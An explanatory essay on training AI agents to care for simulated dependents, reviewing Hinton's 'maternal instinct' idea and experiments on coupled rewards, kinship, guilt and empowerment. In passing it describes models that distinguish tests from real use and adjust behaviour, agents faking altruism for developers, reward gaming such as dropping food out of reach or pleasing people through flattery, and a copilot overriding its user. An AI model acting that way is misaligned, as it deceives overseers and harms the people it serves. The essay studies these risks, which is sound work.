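# Training AI agents to care for dependents, and whether that care extends to humans

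## What the proposal is and where it came from

Several writers on AI safety have proposed training AI agents in simulated worlds where weaker agents depend on them. They hope the trained agents will develop a lasting concern for others that later extends to humans. The idea draws on parental care in animals and on the worry that AI systems may become too capable for people to control. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, made a version of it widely known in August 2025, when he said that AI needs "maternal instincts".

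### A caretaker and a dependent

In a simple example, a small simulated field has berry bushes at one end and a den at the other. One agent, the caretaker, scores a point for every berry it puts in a store beside the bushes. A second agent, the dependent, cannot leave the den and starves unless it gets a berry every twenty ticks of the simulation's clock. The caretaker can store a berry every two ticks, but a delivery to the den and back takes ten. Over 1,000 ticks, a caretaker that ignores the den stores 500 berries. One that makes a delivery every twenty ticks keeps the dependent alive but stores 250, because it spends half its time on deliveries.

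Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train such an agent. At each tick the agent observes its surroundings and acts, and the simulation returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability based on what the agent observes. In modern systems, a neural network computes these probabilities. The training program runs the simulation many times and adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more probable. It usually tries to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are the rewards on successive ticks and γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count a little less. If the reward counts only stored berries, training produces neglect, because neglect earns 500 points and care earns 250. A designer who wants the dependent fed must include its survival in the reward. In this field, ignoring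 γ, survival must be worth more than 250 points a run.

Suppose the designer does this and the caretaker now feeds its dependent reliably. Several rules would produce that behaviour. The network may have learned to carry a berry to the den every twenty ticks, to keep a certain energy reading above zero, to keep this particular agent alive, or to find out what another agent lacks and supply it. All four earn the same reward in the training field, but they would lead to different behaviour if the den moved, the dependent needed water instead of berries, or a second dependent turned up. The proposal depends on transfer, which is the appearance of a trained behaviour in situations, or toward beings, absent from training. Only the last of the four rules would transfer far. An agent that had learned it would have what psychologists call a prosocial disposition, a stable tendency to benefit others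 that does not need a reward on each occasion. "Care" here means that tendency, and the argument does not require the agent to feel anything.

The caretaker in the field starts with an untrained network and learns only about the field. Developers first train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune them by training them further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A language model has therefore learned from a great many descriptions of parents and children before anyone trains it to look after something. One contributor to the online discussion of these ideas concluded that this leaves little to do, because telling the model to love people as a parent loves a child would produce the whole pattern of behaviour. Such an instruction can make a model act like a caring parent, but it doesn't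 show whether the model would keep doing so when the instruction changes or when care gets in the way of another task.

### The role-reversal argument

In ordinary AI training, humans have power over the AI because they set the tasks, decide what earns reward and can stop the run. The systems that worry Hinton would be more powerful than the people around them, so this training would have taught them little about the situation that matters most. The role-reversal argument starts from this mismatch. A caretaker's position is roughly that of an AI far more capable than humans, since it could neglect the weaker side without suffering for it and the weaker side could not stop it. If people will one day have to rely on how an AI behaves when it holds the power, its training should include such cases.

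The argument is hard to fault on the structure of the situation, but the two cases are much less alike in content. The dependent in the field has one need, and a single number records how well the caretaker meets it, whereas people disagree about what is good for them and might prefer to provide for themselves. The argument also omits the developer, who still has power over the caretaker while the caretaker has power over the dependent. A sufficiently capable caretaker might feed the dependent only because of the developer's power over it.

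Agents trained only to cooperate with one another often learn reciprocity, in which each helps those who help it. Suppose that helping lowers an agent's reward by c now and raises it by b later with probability p. An agent that counts only its own gains does better by helping if p × b is greater than c. If the partner can never repay, b is zero, and no value of p makes helping worthwhile. One forum contributor argued that humans would be this kind of partner to a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), so an agent that has only met others able to repay it has learned a form of cooperation that would fail when people need it most. The contributor therefore proposed adding beings to the training world that can give nothing back.

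Reciprocity might still protect people for a while. AI systems need humans to run power stations and build chips. As long as they do, b stays above zero, but b shrinks as machines take over that work.

Another forum design tries to preserve reciprocity by extending it to agents of unequal ability. Every agent in this world can expect to eventually meet a much cleverer one, which will treat it the way it treated those below it, and weak agents can band together against a strong one. Each agent then has a selfish reason to treat weaker agents decently. But this reason depends on the agent believing it will meet a stronger one, so an AI with good grounds for thinking itself the most capable agent in existence would no longer have it.

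### Where the idea came from

Jacob Cannell set out an early and ambitious version of the proposal in a 2022 essay. He proposed growing AI agents in closed simulated worlds, observing whether they behave altruistically, and further developing only the designs that do. The agents would know nothing of the outside world, so they would have no reason to fake altruism for their makers. Language models cannot meet that condition because the text they learn from describes the outside world, including AI testing. According to Fabbretti's *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 warned that some models can distinguish a test from real use and adjust their behavior.

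A proposal on an AI-safety forum uses animal parents as a model for training AI agents. A mother is a powerful agent who responds to the needs of a weak one, and maternal care still works far from the conditions in which it evolved. Stray animals, for example, manage to raise their young in modern cities. The proposed training run has two phases. First, an agent is rewarded for its own survival. Then a slower, more fragile "baby" agent appears beside it, and the older agent's reward now depends entirely on how long the baby lives. In a longer version, the baby later has a baby of its own, and its reward changes in the same way.

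The author expects survival time to be a poor measure of welfare once a capable agent pursues it hard. For example, a baby sealed in a box may live a long time. Researchers would therefore study the trained agent's network rather than deploy the agent. They would find the part that produces the care, learn how to point it at a different target, and rebuild it with humans as the target. The author also makes a testable prediction. Animal parents sometimes abandon their young when food is short and they can breed again. If an agent only ever gets one baby, training should never produce a switch that turns off care in this way, because such a switch would be useless.

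A different forum proposal uses a large, varied group of agents instead of a family. Agents with different goals and very different abilities play a long series of games with one another and with older versions of themselves, and each agent's reward depends partly on the rewards of the others. A critic pointed out that an agent that values the success of others would behave the same way in training as one that values its own score and helps because helping raises it. The second kind would stop helping as soon as it had an easier way to raise its score, for instance by manufacturing trillions of easily satisfied agents whose contentment outweighs everybody else's. Developers could tempt the agents to cheat to tell the two kinds apart, but that works only until an agent realises that it is in training.

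The defender replied that training gives the agent habits that earned reward in the past, rather than making reward its goal, much as evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and a fondness for big eyes. The defender also argued that because humans developed some altruism under rather weak incentives, a world built to reward helping should produce more. A third participant thought humans were a poor benchmark, since most people would destroy an obscure beetle's nest if it stood in the way of something they cared about. The defender has a point about reward and goals, but the beetle example raises a difficulty for the proposal, because the process that produces a habit of helping also determines whom the agent helps, and nobody in this scheme chooses who that will be.

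Elsewhere on the forums, a contributor suggested training AI systems to help weaker ones, in case the habit generalises to people. This help would include teaching others to solve problems for themselves. One practical advantage is that developers already have many older and smaller models that could serve as dependents.

The research company Softmax uses similar tools but has a different goal. Its undated mission statement, *Align to flourish*, describes reinforcement learning with many agents in simple game-like worlds. Softmax first wants the agents to learn to align with each other in small groups. It then hopes to treat each group as one larger agent, train the larger agents together, and repeat the cycle until the agents can align with humans in the same way. Softmax calls this organic alignment and compares it to the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs but share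 an interest in the health of the organism. It regards systems of rules and obedience as a trap because, in its view, they work less well the stronger the AI is.

However, the groups that Softmax describes rest on mutual interdependence, while the dependent in the den contributes nothing to anyone. If the programme succeeds, it will produce agents that share goals with partners they need. That would leave open how the agents would treat someone the group doesn't need, which is the important question for humans living alongside a superintelligence.

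Hinton started from the danger of AI rather than from a training method. In July 2025, he said in the One Decision podcast episode *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025) that the only hope was a benevolent superintelligence and that nobody knew how to make one. When the host asked how one might try, he compared developers to parents. He said that rewards and punishments help but good example matters most, and that current models learn from everything on the web, including the diaries of serial killers. Less than three weeks after the episode came out, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he reversed the roles, making the AI the mother and humanity the baby. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* that his reason was that we know of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent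 one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". In December 2025, Zhao (2025) wrote that Hinton admitted he had held this view for only a few months.

He has kept repeating the metaphor, which a TechCentral.ie columnist called sexist after noting a Canadian radio interview from February 2026. In September 2026, he said that the main concern of current AI systems is to achieve whatever goal people give them, and that we might be safer if their main concern were our well-being (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In October, at the Starmus science festival in the Canary Islands, he called for AI that cares about people even more than about itself. Fabbretti reports that he also complained that almost nobody is working on the problem.

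Hinton seems to have become less sure that AI systems would keep a maternal instinct. In Las Vegas he argued that most AI mothers would not want to get rid of theirs, because they would not want us to die. This reasoning holds for an agent that already cares about people and judges any change to itself by its present goals, since that agent has a reason to keep caring. It does not apply to an agent whose care is a shallow habit, and it does not explain how to produce the care in the first place. By October 2026 Hinton was questioning whether developers could build in a protective disposition that survives in a system able to change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), which draws on reports by the Spanish news agency EFE.

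Hinton does not describe a training world, a reward or a test in any of these statements. He names a goal and says that the research on reaching it remains to be done. Cannell and the forum writers sketch methods but report no results. An experiment in which simulated babies failed to produce lasting care would therefore be evidence against a particular method, but not against Hinton's goal. Hinton's reputation is also not evidence that any of the methods would work.

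### Four steps from the field to people

For the method to work, four things have to hold.

1. The caretaker learns to help. This can fail even while the reward climbs. If the simulation counts deliveries and not the dependent's condition, a caretaker can collect its points by dropping berries where the dependent cannot reach them.
2. The help lasts when the reward for it stops. Here it matters whether the caretaker is still learning. A network that no longer changes will go on doing what it did, which proves little. If learning continues and only stored berries count, every further round of training pushes toward neglect, 500 points against 250.
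3. The help reaches dependents the caretaker has never met, including ones that look different or need something else.
4. The help reaches humans, and serves their welfare: their health, their safety and their freedom to choose, as distinct from how pleased they are with an answer.

Success at one step is only weak evidence of success at the next. A caretaker may feed its own dependent indefinitely but ignore a stranger, or it may help every simulated creature it meets but have no concept of a person.

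As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained an agent on simulated dependents and then measured how it treats people. Existing work covers single steps of the chain, such as Balogh's mother-and-child networks, which bear on the second. Small game-playing agents cannot attempt the fourth step, because a network whose only actions are walking and dropping berries cannot help or harm a person. Language models can, but the studies of how their good behaviour spreads start from other kinds of training. To test the whole chain, researchers could train a language model to act in simulated worlds that contain dependents, train a copy for just as long in the same worlds without them, and compare how the two treat people.

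## Making a dependent's welfare part of the caretaker's reward

Several researchers have made a dependent's welfare part of the caretaker's reward in very small simulated worlds. Their results bear on the first of the four steps, whether the caretaker learns to help, and on how much the dependent's condition has to count in the reward before it does. The most direct experiments come from Naoto Yoshida of Kyoto University and Kingson Man of the company Feeling Machines. They built three such worlds in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), they added caretakers that have to work out the dependent's condition for themselves.

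### A reward for staying well

Living things keep conditions such as body temperature and blood sugar within the range they can survive, a process called homeostasis. Yoshida and Man gave each agent an energy level to regulate in the same way. An agent's drive, D, measures how far its energy is from the ideal level. The agent's reward on each tick is β(D_t − D_{t+1}), where β is a scaling constant, so it earns reward by eating when hungry and loses reward when its energy runs down.

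If later rewards count a little less, as before, the total reward is β[D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)]. The agent cannot change D₀, its drive at the start, so it does best by keeping its later drive low on average. When an episode (one play-through of the world) ends, the agent earns no more reward, which is worth exactly as much as staying at its last drive level forever. A well-fed caretaker therefore loses nothing when an episode ends, even if it ends because the dependent starved.

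### Seeing hunger and sharing it

The simplest world imitates an experiment by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh with a neighbour that had none. In the simulation, the caretaker has endless food and the dependent cannot reach it. Each has either High or Low energy. On every tick, the caretaker either eats, which sets its own energy to High, or passes food, which sets the dependent's energy to High. Whichever gets no food falls from High to Low with probability 0.1, and an agent at Low stays there until it gets food. The episode ends when either has been at Low for ten ticks in a row, or after 2,000 ticks.

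The drive in this world is −ln P*, where P* is 0.95 for High energy and 0.05 for Low, so the drive is about 0.05 at High and 3.00 at Low. A caretaker that counts only its own drive should always eat, because eating guarantees High energy on the next tick and passing food never does better.

To give the caretaker a reason to share, Yoshida and Man changed its drive to D = D_self + w·D_partner. The coupling weight w is how much the dependent's condition counts relative to the caretaker's own, and they set it to 0.5. They also varied whether the caretaker could see the dependent's energy, which gave four conditions:

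- **None:** the caretaker neither sees the dependent's energy nor shares its drive.
- **Cognitive:** it sees the energy, but only its own drive counts.
- **Affective:** it shares the drive but cannot see the energy.
- **Full:** it does both.

The middle two names come from psychology, where cognitive empathy means working out what another feels and affective empathy means feeling it too.

Yoshida and Man trained small neural networks 20 times in each condition with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Caretakers in the cognitive condition could see the dependent's need but behaved much like those in the none condition, which hardly ever passed food, and their episodes stayed short throughout training. A dependent that starts at High and never gets food lasts about 20 ticks on average, ten before its energy falls and ten more before the episode ends. In the affective and full conditions,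 the caretakers learned to keep both agents fed, and the episodes became long.

The two successful groups fed the dependent differently. Affective caretakers passed food often and regardless of need, since they could not tell when the dependent was hungry. Full caretakers were more likely to pass it when the dependent's energy was Low. Sharing the dependent's drive motivated both groups to feed it, and seeing its energy let full caretakers do so without wasting food.

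### How much the dependent has to count

The food-sharing world is simple enough to work out by hand. A fall from High to Low raises an agent's drive by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. With β set to 1, which does not affect the choice, the caretaker's expected reward on the next tick is as follows.

| Caretaker | Dependent | Reward for eating | Reward for passing | Better choice at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
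| High | Low | 0 | 2.94 × (w − 0.1) | Pass |
| Low | Low | 2.94 | 2.94 × w | Eat |
| High | High | −0.294 × w | −0.294 | Eat |
| Low | High | 2.94 × (1 − 0.1w) | 0 | Eat |

In the first row, passing food adds 2.94w to the caretaker's reward through the dependent. It also lowers the reward from the caretaker's own welfare by 0.294 on average, because the caretaker has a one-in-ten chance of going hungry itself. A fed caretaker therefore gains by feeding a hungry dependent when w is above 0.1. When both are hungry, the caretaker feeds itself first if w is below 1. When w is 0.5, the caretaker follows both rules, passing food in about one tick out of eleven, and the dependent never goes hungry for more than two ticks.

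This calculation ignores everything after the next tick. Looking further ahead makes helping more attractive, because a hungry caretaker can eat straight away, while a hungry dependent stays hungry until someone feeds it. With the γ of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man used, a caretaker that could see both energy levels would do better by feeding the dependent than by neglecting it once the weight reached about 0.01. They tested only a weight of 0.5, which is far higher, so the experiments don't show how reliably training finds the helpful behaviour when the incentive is weak.

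The affective caretaker can't follow the table because it can't observe which row applies. If it has to pass food at fixed intervals, its average drive is lowest when it eats and passes on alternate ticks. The dependent then gets over five times as much food as it would from a caretaker that could observe its energy, which fits the indiscriminate feeding that Yoshida and Man observed.

### Fetching and rescuing

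In the other two worlds, helping takes a series of actions. The grid world has five positions in a row, with the dependent stuck at the left end and the food at the right. The caretaker needs ten ticks to walk from the dependent to the food, pick some up, carry it back and hand it over. Energy is now a number between −1 and 1 that falls by 0.003 per tick and rises by 0.1 with each meal. The ideal is 0, the drive is the square of the energy, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range.

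A meal given at energy s changes the drive by (s + 0.1)² − s² = 0.2s + 0.01. It therefore helps the dependent only if s is below −0.05, and it helps more the hungrier the dependent is. Feeding without looking is worse here than in the first world, because another meal harms a dependent that has had enough. The affective caretakers fed their dependents at many different energy levels, so the dependents' drive varied widely. They still kept their dependents alive much longer than caretakers in the none and cognitive conditions did, and the full caretakers also succeeded.

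In the third simulated world, two agents roam an open field, and either may need the other's help. An agent whose energy drops below −0.7 cannot move, and accidents occasionally push a healthy agent down to that level. It then has about 300 ticks to live unless the other brings it food. Coupled agents learned to bring the food. In one example from the affective condition, an agent collected a pellet and carried it to its stranded partner, which could then move again.

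Uncoupled agents in the field did not learn to rescue each other, although a rescued partner could later return the favour. This result provides little evidence about reciprocity, because accidents happened only about once in 1,000 ticks. With γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 ticks away counts for about 0.00004 of its value, so the agents would ignore almost any favour that took that long to be returned.

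The weight needed for helping also varies widely between worlds. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the first two worlds around a hand-written program that plans ahead but doesn't learn. In the food-sharing version, a caretaker with moderate energy gave its one item of food to a hungrier dependent only when the weight reached about 0.91. In the corridor version, which resembles the grid, it helped at a weight of 0.25, the smallest nonzero weight tested, as long as living and moving used little energy. When they used more, no weight up to 1 produced a rescue. Even under the easier conditions, the delivery took nine ticks and the program planned only ten ahead, which left little room for a harder delivery. A caretaker can thus give the dependent's condition as much weight as its own and still fail to help, because helping uses too much energy or takes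 longer than it can plan ahead.

### Reading the dependent's state

In the experiments so far, the simulation gave the caretaker the dependent's exact energy level. A machine looking after people would have to judge their needs from what they say and do. Yoshida and Man's 2025 experiments come slightly closer to this by giving each agent an outward expression, a set of five numbers that serves as a face.

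Both agents have the same fixed neural network, with random weights, that turns an agent's energy into its expression. The caretaker knows its own energy and expression, so it can train a second network, the decoder, to estimate energy from expression. Training reduces the mean squared error of these estimates. The caretaker then applies the decoder to the dependent's expression and puts the estimate into the coupled drive, again with a weight of 0.5. In effect, the caretaker assumes that the dependent has the same expression it would have at the same energy level.

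The method worked in both the food-sharing and the grid worlds. In the grid, episodes averaged 356 ticks when caretakers saw the dependent's expression without sharing its drive, and 342 when they saw its decoded energy instead. A dependent that starts at the ideal level and never eats lasts 333 ticks, so these caretakers did almost nothing for it. Episodes averaged 2,147 ticks in the affective condition. In the full condition, they averaged 2,625 with the raw expression and 2,812 with the decoded energy. Each of these last three averages is uncertain by several hundred ticks, so the three successful versions can't be ranked.

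Yoshida and Man also ran the experiment with untrained decoders. In the grid, the affective caretakers still averaged 1,628 ticks and the full ones a little over 1,100, three to five times as long as the caretakers that did not share the drive. A caretaker can therefore keep its dependent alive for a long time without reading the dependent's state correctly. Yoshida and Man suspect that this is related to energy being a continuous number in the grid, but they leave the question open. An untrained decoder's output may often rise or fall with the dependent's energy, so that a caretaker trying to improve that output sometimes feeds the dependent by accident.

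The decoder's central assumption would fail with humans. People express need differently from machines and from one another, and they often hide pain or smile out of politeness. A decoder trained on the caretaker's own states also has no examples of needs that the caretaker never has. If those states are only high and low energy, the decoder cannot learn from them to recognize loneliness or the wish to decide something for oneself.

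The incentive is also a problem because the caretaker earns reward when its estimate of the dependent's drive falls, whether or not the dependent is better off. In Yoshida and Man's worlds, the caretaker can change the dependent's expression only by changing the dependent's energy. A system that talks to people could also make them look content in other ways, such as flattery, and would earn the same reward.

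### Letting kinship set the weight

Yoshida and Man chose 0.5 by hand. Biology offers a less arbitrary way to choose, because evolution has already shaped how much animals give up for one another. Under Hamilton's rule, a tendency to help can spread if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by how closely the two are related, is greater than the cost to the helper. The threshold in the food-sharing world has the same form, with a cost of 0.294, a benefit of 2.94 and w in place of relatedness.

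*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) built this rule into the reward. Each agent has a genotype, a short list of numbers that stand for genes. The similarity h between two agents is the fraction of positions at which their lists match, so the lists 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 0 have a similarity of 3/4. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times the other's. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Cooperating with a relative whose similarity is 3/4 then changes the agent's reward by 0.75 × 2 − 1 = 0.5, while cooperating with a stranger that shares none of its genes lowers it by 1.

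Rosseau and colleagues tested the reward on 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six two-valued genes. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting always pays the individual more, against all the others. The agents could recognise their opponents but did not know their genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose genetic similarity to them exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the shared payoffs, they all defected. In a second experiment, the agents could not tell their opponents apart, so they had to treat them all alike. They cooperated more when most of their neighbours were relatives.

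Metta AI, an open-source project with an installation profile for Softmax employees, applies a similar idea in a more complex world. Its agents receive a share of one another's rewards, and kinship scores determine how large that share is. They earn reward by collecting diamonds, turning them into energy and using the energy at an altar. They can also share what they have, attack one another or put up shields. The project plans to add a form of mate selection in which agents give something up to share future rewards. In the talk *Metta Learning: Love Is All You Need*, Bloomin expressed the belief that such worlds may produce both general intelligence and cooperation. Neither the talk's summary nor the project's description reports an experiment that tests this.

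Kinship is an awkward model for the care of humans, because humans share no genes with an AI. Rosseau and colleagues expect their reward to make agents indifferent to others that share none of their genes, and to favour close relatives when resources run short. Metta AI describes agents that coordinate with close kin and compete with strangers. A designer could enter a high kinship score for humans, but that score would be a coupling weight chosen by hand, without biology as a guide to its size.

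*Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) bases relatedness on agents' tasks and goals instead of genes, and measures an agent's fitness by how productively it completes them. That suits a team of robots, but the dependent in the den completes no tasks, so feeding it would not raise any agent's productivity.

Language models can also show something like family loyalty without anyone writing a kinship score. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate toward instances of their own model family than toward other models, while Grok 4.3 was less so.

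### Estimating the weight from guilt

Another way to choose the weight is to measure how much people mind harming one another. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose between a safe sum of money and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes, either for themselves alone or for themselves and a partner. At other times the partner appeared to choose for both. When the partner did badly in the lottery, participants' happiness fell further if they, rather than the partner, had made the choice. Gädeke and colleagues treat this extra fall as guilt, and found it was associated with greater activity in the left anterior insula, a brain region earlier studies had linked to guilt.

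Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, set a coupling weight using data from the brain-scanner part of this research. They call their method neurally grounded, but they used only the choices and happiness ratings, not the brain images. They estimated the extra fall in happiness at 1.118 points on a scale from 0 to 100, then trained pairs of agents on a similar lottery game with 1.118 as the weight. An agent that chooses the lottery for both of them loses 1.118 times the amount by which its partner's winnings fall short of the lottery's average. If the two outcomes lie 15 above and 15 below that average, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 15 × 1.118, or about 8.4. The agent then does better with the safe sum unless the lottery's average is at least 8.4 higher.

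The trained agents chose the safe sum 46% of the time, close to the human participants' 48%. The rate was 40% for agents with a weight of 1, 15% for those with a weight of 0.5, and 10% for selfish agents. Mehta and Shah conclude that a weight taken from human data can bring agents closer to human behaviour than one chosen by a designer.

The evidence for this is weak. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with any value from about −13 to 16, including no guilt. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not statistically significant and treat it as a starting assumption. It is also in happiness points per bad outcome, while the weight in the game compares one agent's money with another's, so the units do not match. Since safe choices became more common as the weight rose from 0 to 1.118, some weight near the top of that range was bound to come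 close to the human figure. Mehta and Shah also trained the agents only once at each weight.

The human figure may have little to do with guilt. In the scanner study, participants took the lottery about as often when they chose for themselves alone as when a partner was involved, so most of their caution must have come from something else, such as ordinary dislike of risk. The simulated agents had no built-in dislike of risk, so all of their caution had to come from the guilt penalty.

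This kind of guilt would also fail to cover the most important case for a caretaker, which is neglect. The penalty applies only when the agent takes a risk and its partner does badly. A caretaker that stored berries while its dependent starved would have taken no risk, so it would receive no penalty.

### Doing what the reward pays for

A sceptic could say that all these agents simply do what earns them reward. Yoshida and Man describe their method as coupling the internal states of two agents, but the coupling is in the caretaker's reward, and the caretaker's energy doesn't fall when the dependent goes hungry. The reward is β(D_self,t − D_self,t+1) + wβ(D_partner,t − D_partner,t+1), which is the caretaker's own reward plus half of what the dependent would earn under the same rule. This is ordinary reward shaping, in which a designer adds terms to the reward to steer what the agent learns.

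Sanyal argues that the rebuilt version is more than a relabelled bonus, because the dependent's distress enters the caretaker's internal state first and affects its choices only from there. Cutting this link, or feeding it the wrong energy reading, stopped the helping, which shows that the caretaker was responding to the dependent's actual state. But Sanyal's program scores its plans on four quantities, and one of them is the combined distress of both agents. A plan therefore scores worse if it leaves the dependent hungry, as it would if the program gave a bonus for the dependent's welfare.

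The failure of the cognitive condition is less informative than it looks. In the food-sharing world, eating is always best for a caretaker that counts only its own drive, so no information about the dependent could have changed what it should do. Balogh similarly proves that a learner stays indifferent to a recipient that is not in its objective. Sanyal concedes the same about the rebuilt version, where setting the weight to zero removes the only way the dependent's state could matter. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that learned to predict their partners cooperated only if they also put weight on their partners' payoffs. These results give reason to doubt that an AI will become kind merely by understanding people better, though understanding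 can still lead to help when helping also serves the helper.

The experiments supplement the algebra with evidence about learning. Nobody programmed the caretakers in the grid to fetch food and carry it to the other end. They learned to do this from a reward that mostly arrives when the dependent eats. The full caretakers also learned to look before they fed. This is a modest success at the first step. Yoshida and Man did not remove the coupling and continue training, or introduce a dependent with a different need, so they have no evidence on the later steps.

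Yoshida and Man's caretakers also could not get away from the dependent's state, which reached them wherever they stood. Letting them leave would reveal more about what they had learned. Albarracin and colleagues distinguish affective empathy, which is resonating with another's feelings, from empathic concern, which is wanting the other to be well. A person upset by someone's suffering can help or leave the room, and only empathic concern rules out leaving.

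Suppose the grid had a wall, and a dependent out of the caretaker's sight added nothing to the caretaker's drive. A dependent at −0.5 has a drive of 0.25. With the weight of 0.5 and the β of 100 that Yoshida and Man used in the grid, the caretaker would earn 4.5 points for bringing it a meal and 12.5 for stepping behind the wall.

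## Helping a dependent by widening its choices

Yoshida and Man could represent the dependent's need as a single number, but designers can rarely do that for people. Several research groups have therefore tried rewards that don't score the dependent's welfare. The caretaker gets more reward when its dependent can reach more possible futures, regardless of which ones the dependent wants.

### Counting futures

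The usual measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is how much an agent's actions can influence its later states. If an agent in state s takes a sequence of T actions, A, and ends in state S_T, its empowerment is

E(s) = max [H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If k outcomes are equally likely, their entropy is log₂ k bits. The first term measures how much the final state varies. The second measures how uncertain the final state remains once the actions are known, so subtracting it leaves only the variation the agent controls. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose among its action sequences. When every action has only one possible outcome, the second term is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

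Suppose the den has two cells in a row, with a door at one end and a field beyond it. The dependent starts next to the door and, on each of two ticks, can step left, step right or stay put. With the door shut, it can end up in either of two cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With the door open, it can also reach the first two cells of the field, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A caretaker rewarded for the dependent's empowerment therefore gains one bit by opening the door, without needing to know whether the dependent wants berries or water. If a wind blew the dependent into one of the four cells at random, regardless of its actions, its final state would vary just as much, but its empowerment would be zero, because the entropy of its final state would be 2 bits whether or not its actions were known.

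An extra option doesn't always help a person. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors. One is too small for the person and another leads to the same place as a third, so the robot gains nothing by opening all four.

### Opening doors and getting out of the way

A helper can calculate another agent's empowerment only if it knows what actions that agent can take and has a simulator in which to try them. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) replaced empowerment with three simpler measures of choice: the number of states the other agent can reach in n steps, the entropy of its state after n steps, and the entropy of its next action. They trained one agent to fetch an apple, froze its network, and then trained a helper whose only reward was how much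 choice the first agent had.

In one small grid, a door on the way to the apple stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead, and gave later rewards enough weight, went to the switch and stayed there. Short-sighted helpers did nothing useful. In another grid, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage, so the first agent needed no help. Far-sighted helpers kept out of its way. Some short-sighted ones blocked the entrance and kept it from the apple, because an agent in a dead end has few moves available.

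Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested helpers in two harder games. In a foraging game where collecting each apple takes two agents, the helper did about as well as one rewarded for the apples themselves. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the first agent from its pursuers, and did so better than helpers that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because helpers get the choice reward at every step, while catches are rare.

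In both games, the measure was the entropy of the first agent's next action, calculated directly from that agent's policy. An agent helping a human would not have access to the human's policy. Entropy is also an odd proxy for freedom, since an agent that knows exactly where it is going scores low even when nothing blocks it.

### The agent and its pet

An experiment with a simulated pet has become a standard example of care that emerges by itself. It appears in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Communications* in 2024). The agent has no task. At each time step, its reward is α·H(A | s) + β·H(S′ | s, a), where the first term measures how varied its own actions are and the second measures how unpredictable the next state is after it acts. Later rewards are discounted slightly.

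The agent shares a grid with a pet that moves at random. A lever in one corner opens or closes a fence, which confines the pet but not the agent. With α at 1 and β at 0, the agent left the fence open about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it had started. When both weights were 1, the agent kept the fence open almost all the time, and the pet roamed the whole grid. This meant giving up some of the agent's own freedom, because both opening and closing the fence would have made its actions more varied.

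This follows from the formula because the pet's location is part of the agent's state, and a pet with more possible moves makes the next state less predictable. In the open, the pet picks among nine moves, which gives log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. Beside a closed fence that blocks three of those moves, it has six, which gives log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. The agent gains the difference by leaving the fence open.

The agent is seeking unpredictability, which the pet happens to provide, although Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call its behaviour a basic form of altruism. In another of their experiments, agents with a positive β were drawn to a room where every move took them to a random neighbouring spot. A pet that sat still would have given the agent no reason to open the fence, however much the pet wanted to leave later. A pet blown about by the wind would have given it as much reason as one that chose its own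 way, because this reward, unlike empowerment, does not distinguish between the two. The researchers calculated the best behaviour exactly instead of training the agent, so the result does not show that an agent would learn to help.

### Assistants for people

Du and colleagues first tested choice-based help on a simulated person in a grid, walled in by four blocks that only a helper could move. A helper that tried to widen the person's choices, by maximising their empowerment, got them to the goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. A helper that guessed the goal from two candidates needed only 2.6 steps when one of them was the true goal, but succeeded in 55% of trials when neither was.

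They then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot that could override their controls. People landed 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included a small bonus for controllability, and 17% when it did not. The bonus was a rough substitute for empowerment. To calculate it, the program simulated ten random flights from the craft's current state and measured how widely their final positions varied. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a landed craft can no longer reach other positions. This kept the craft's options open even though the player wanted to land.

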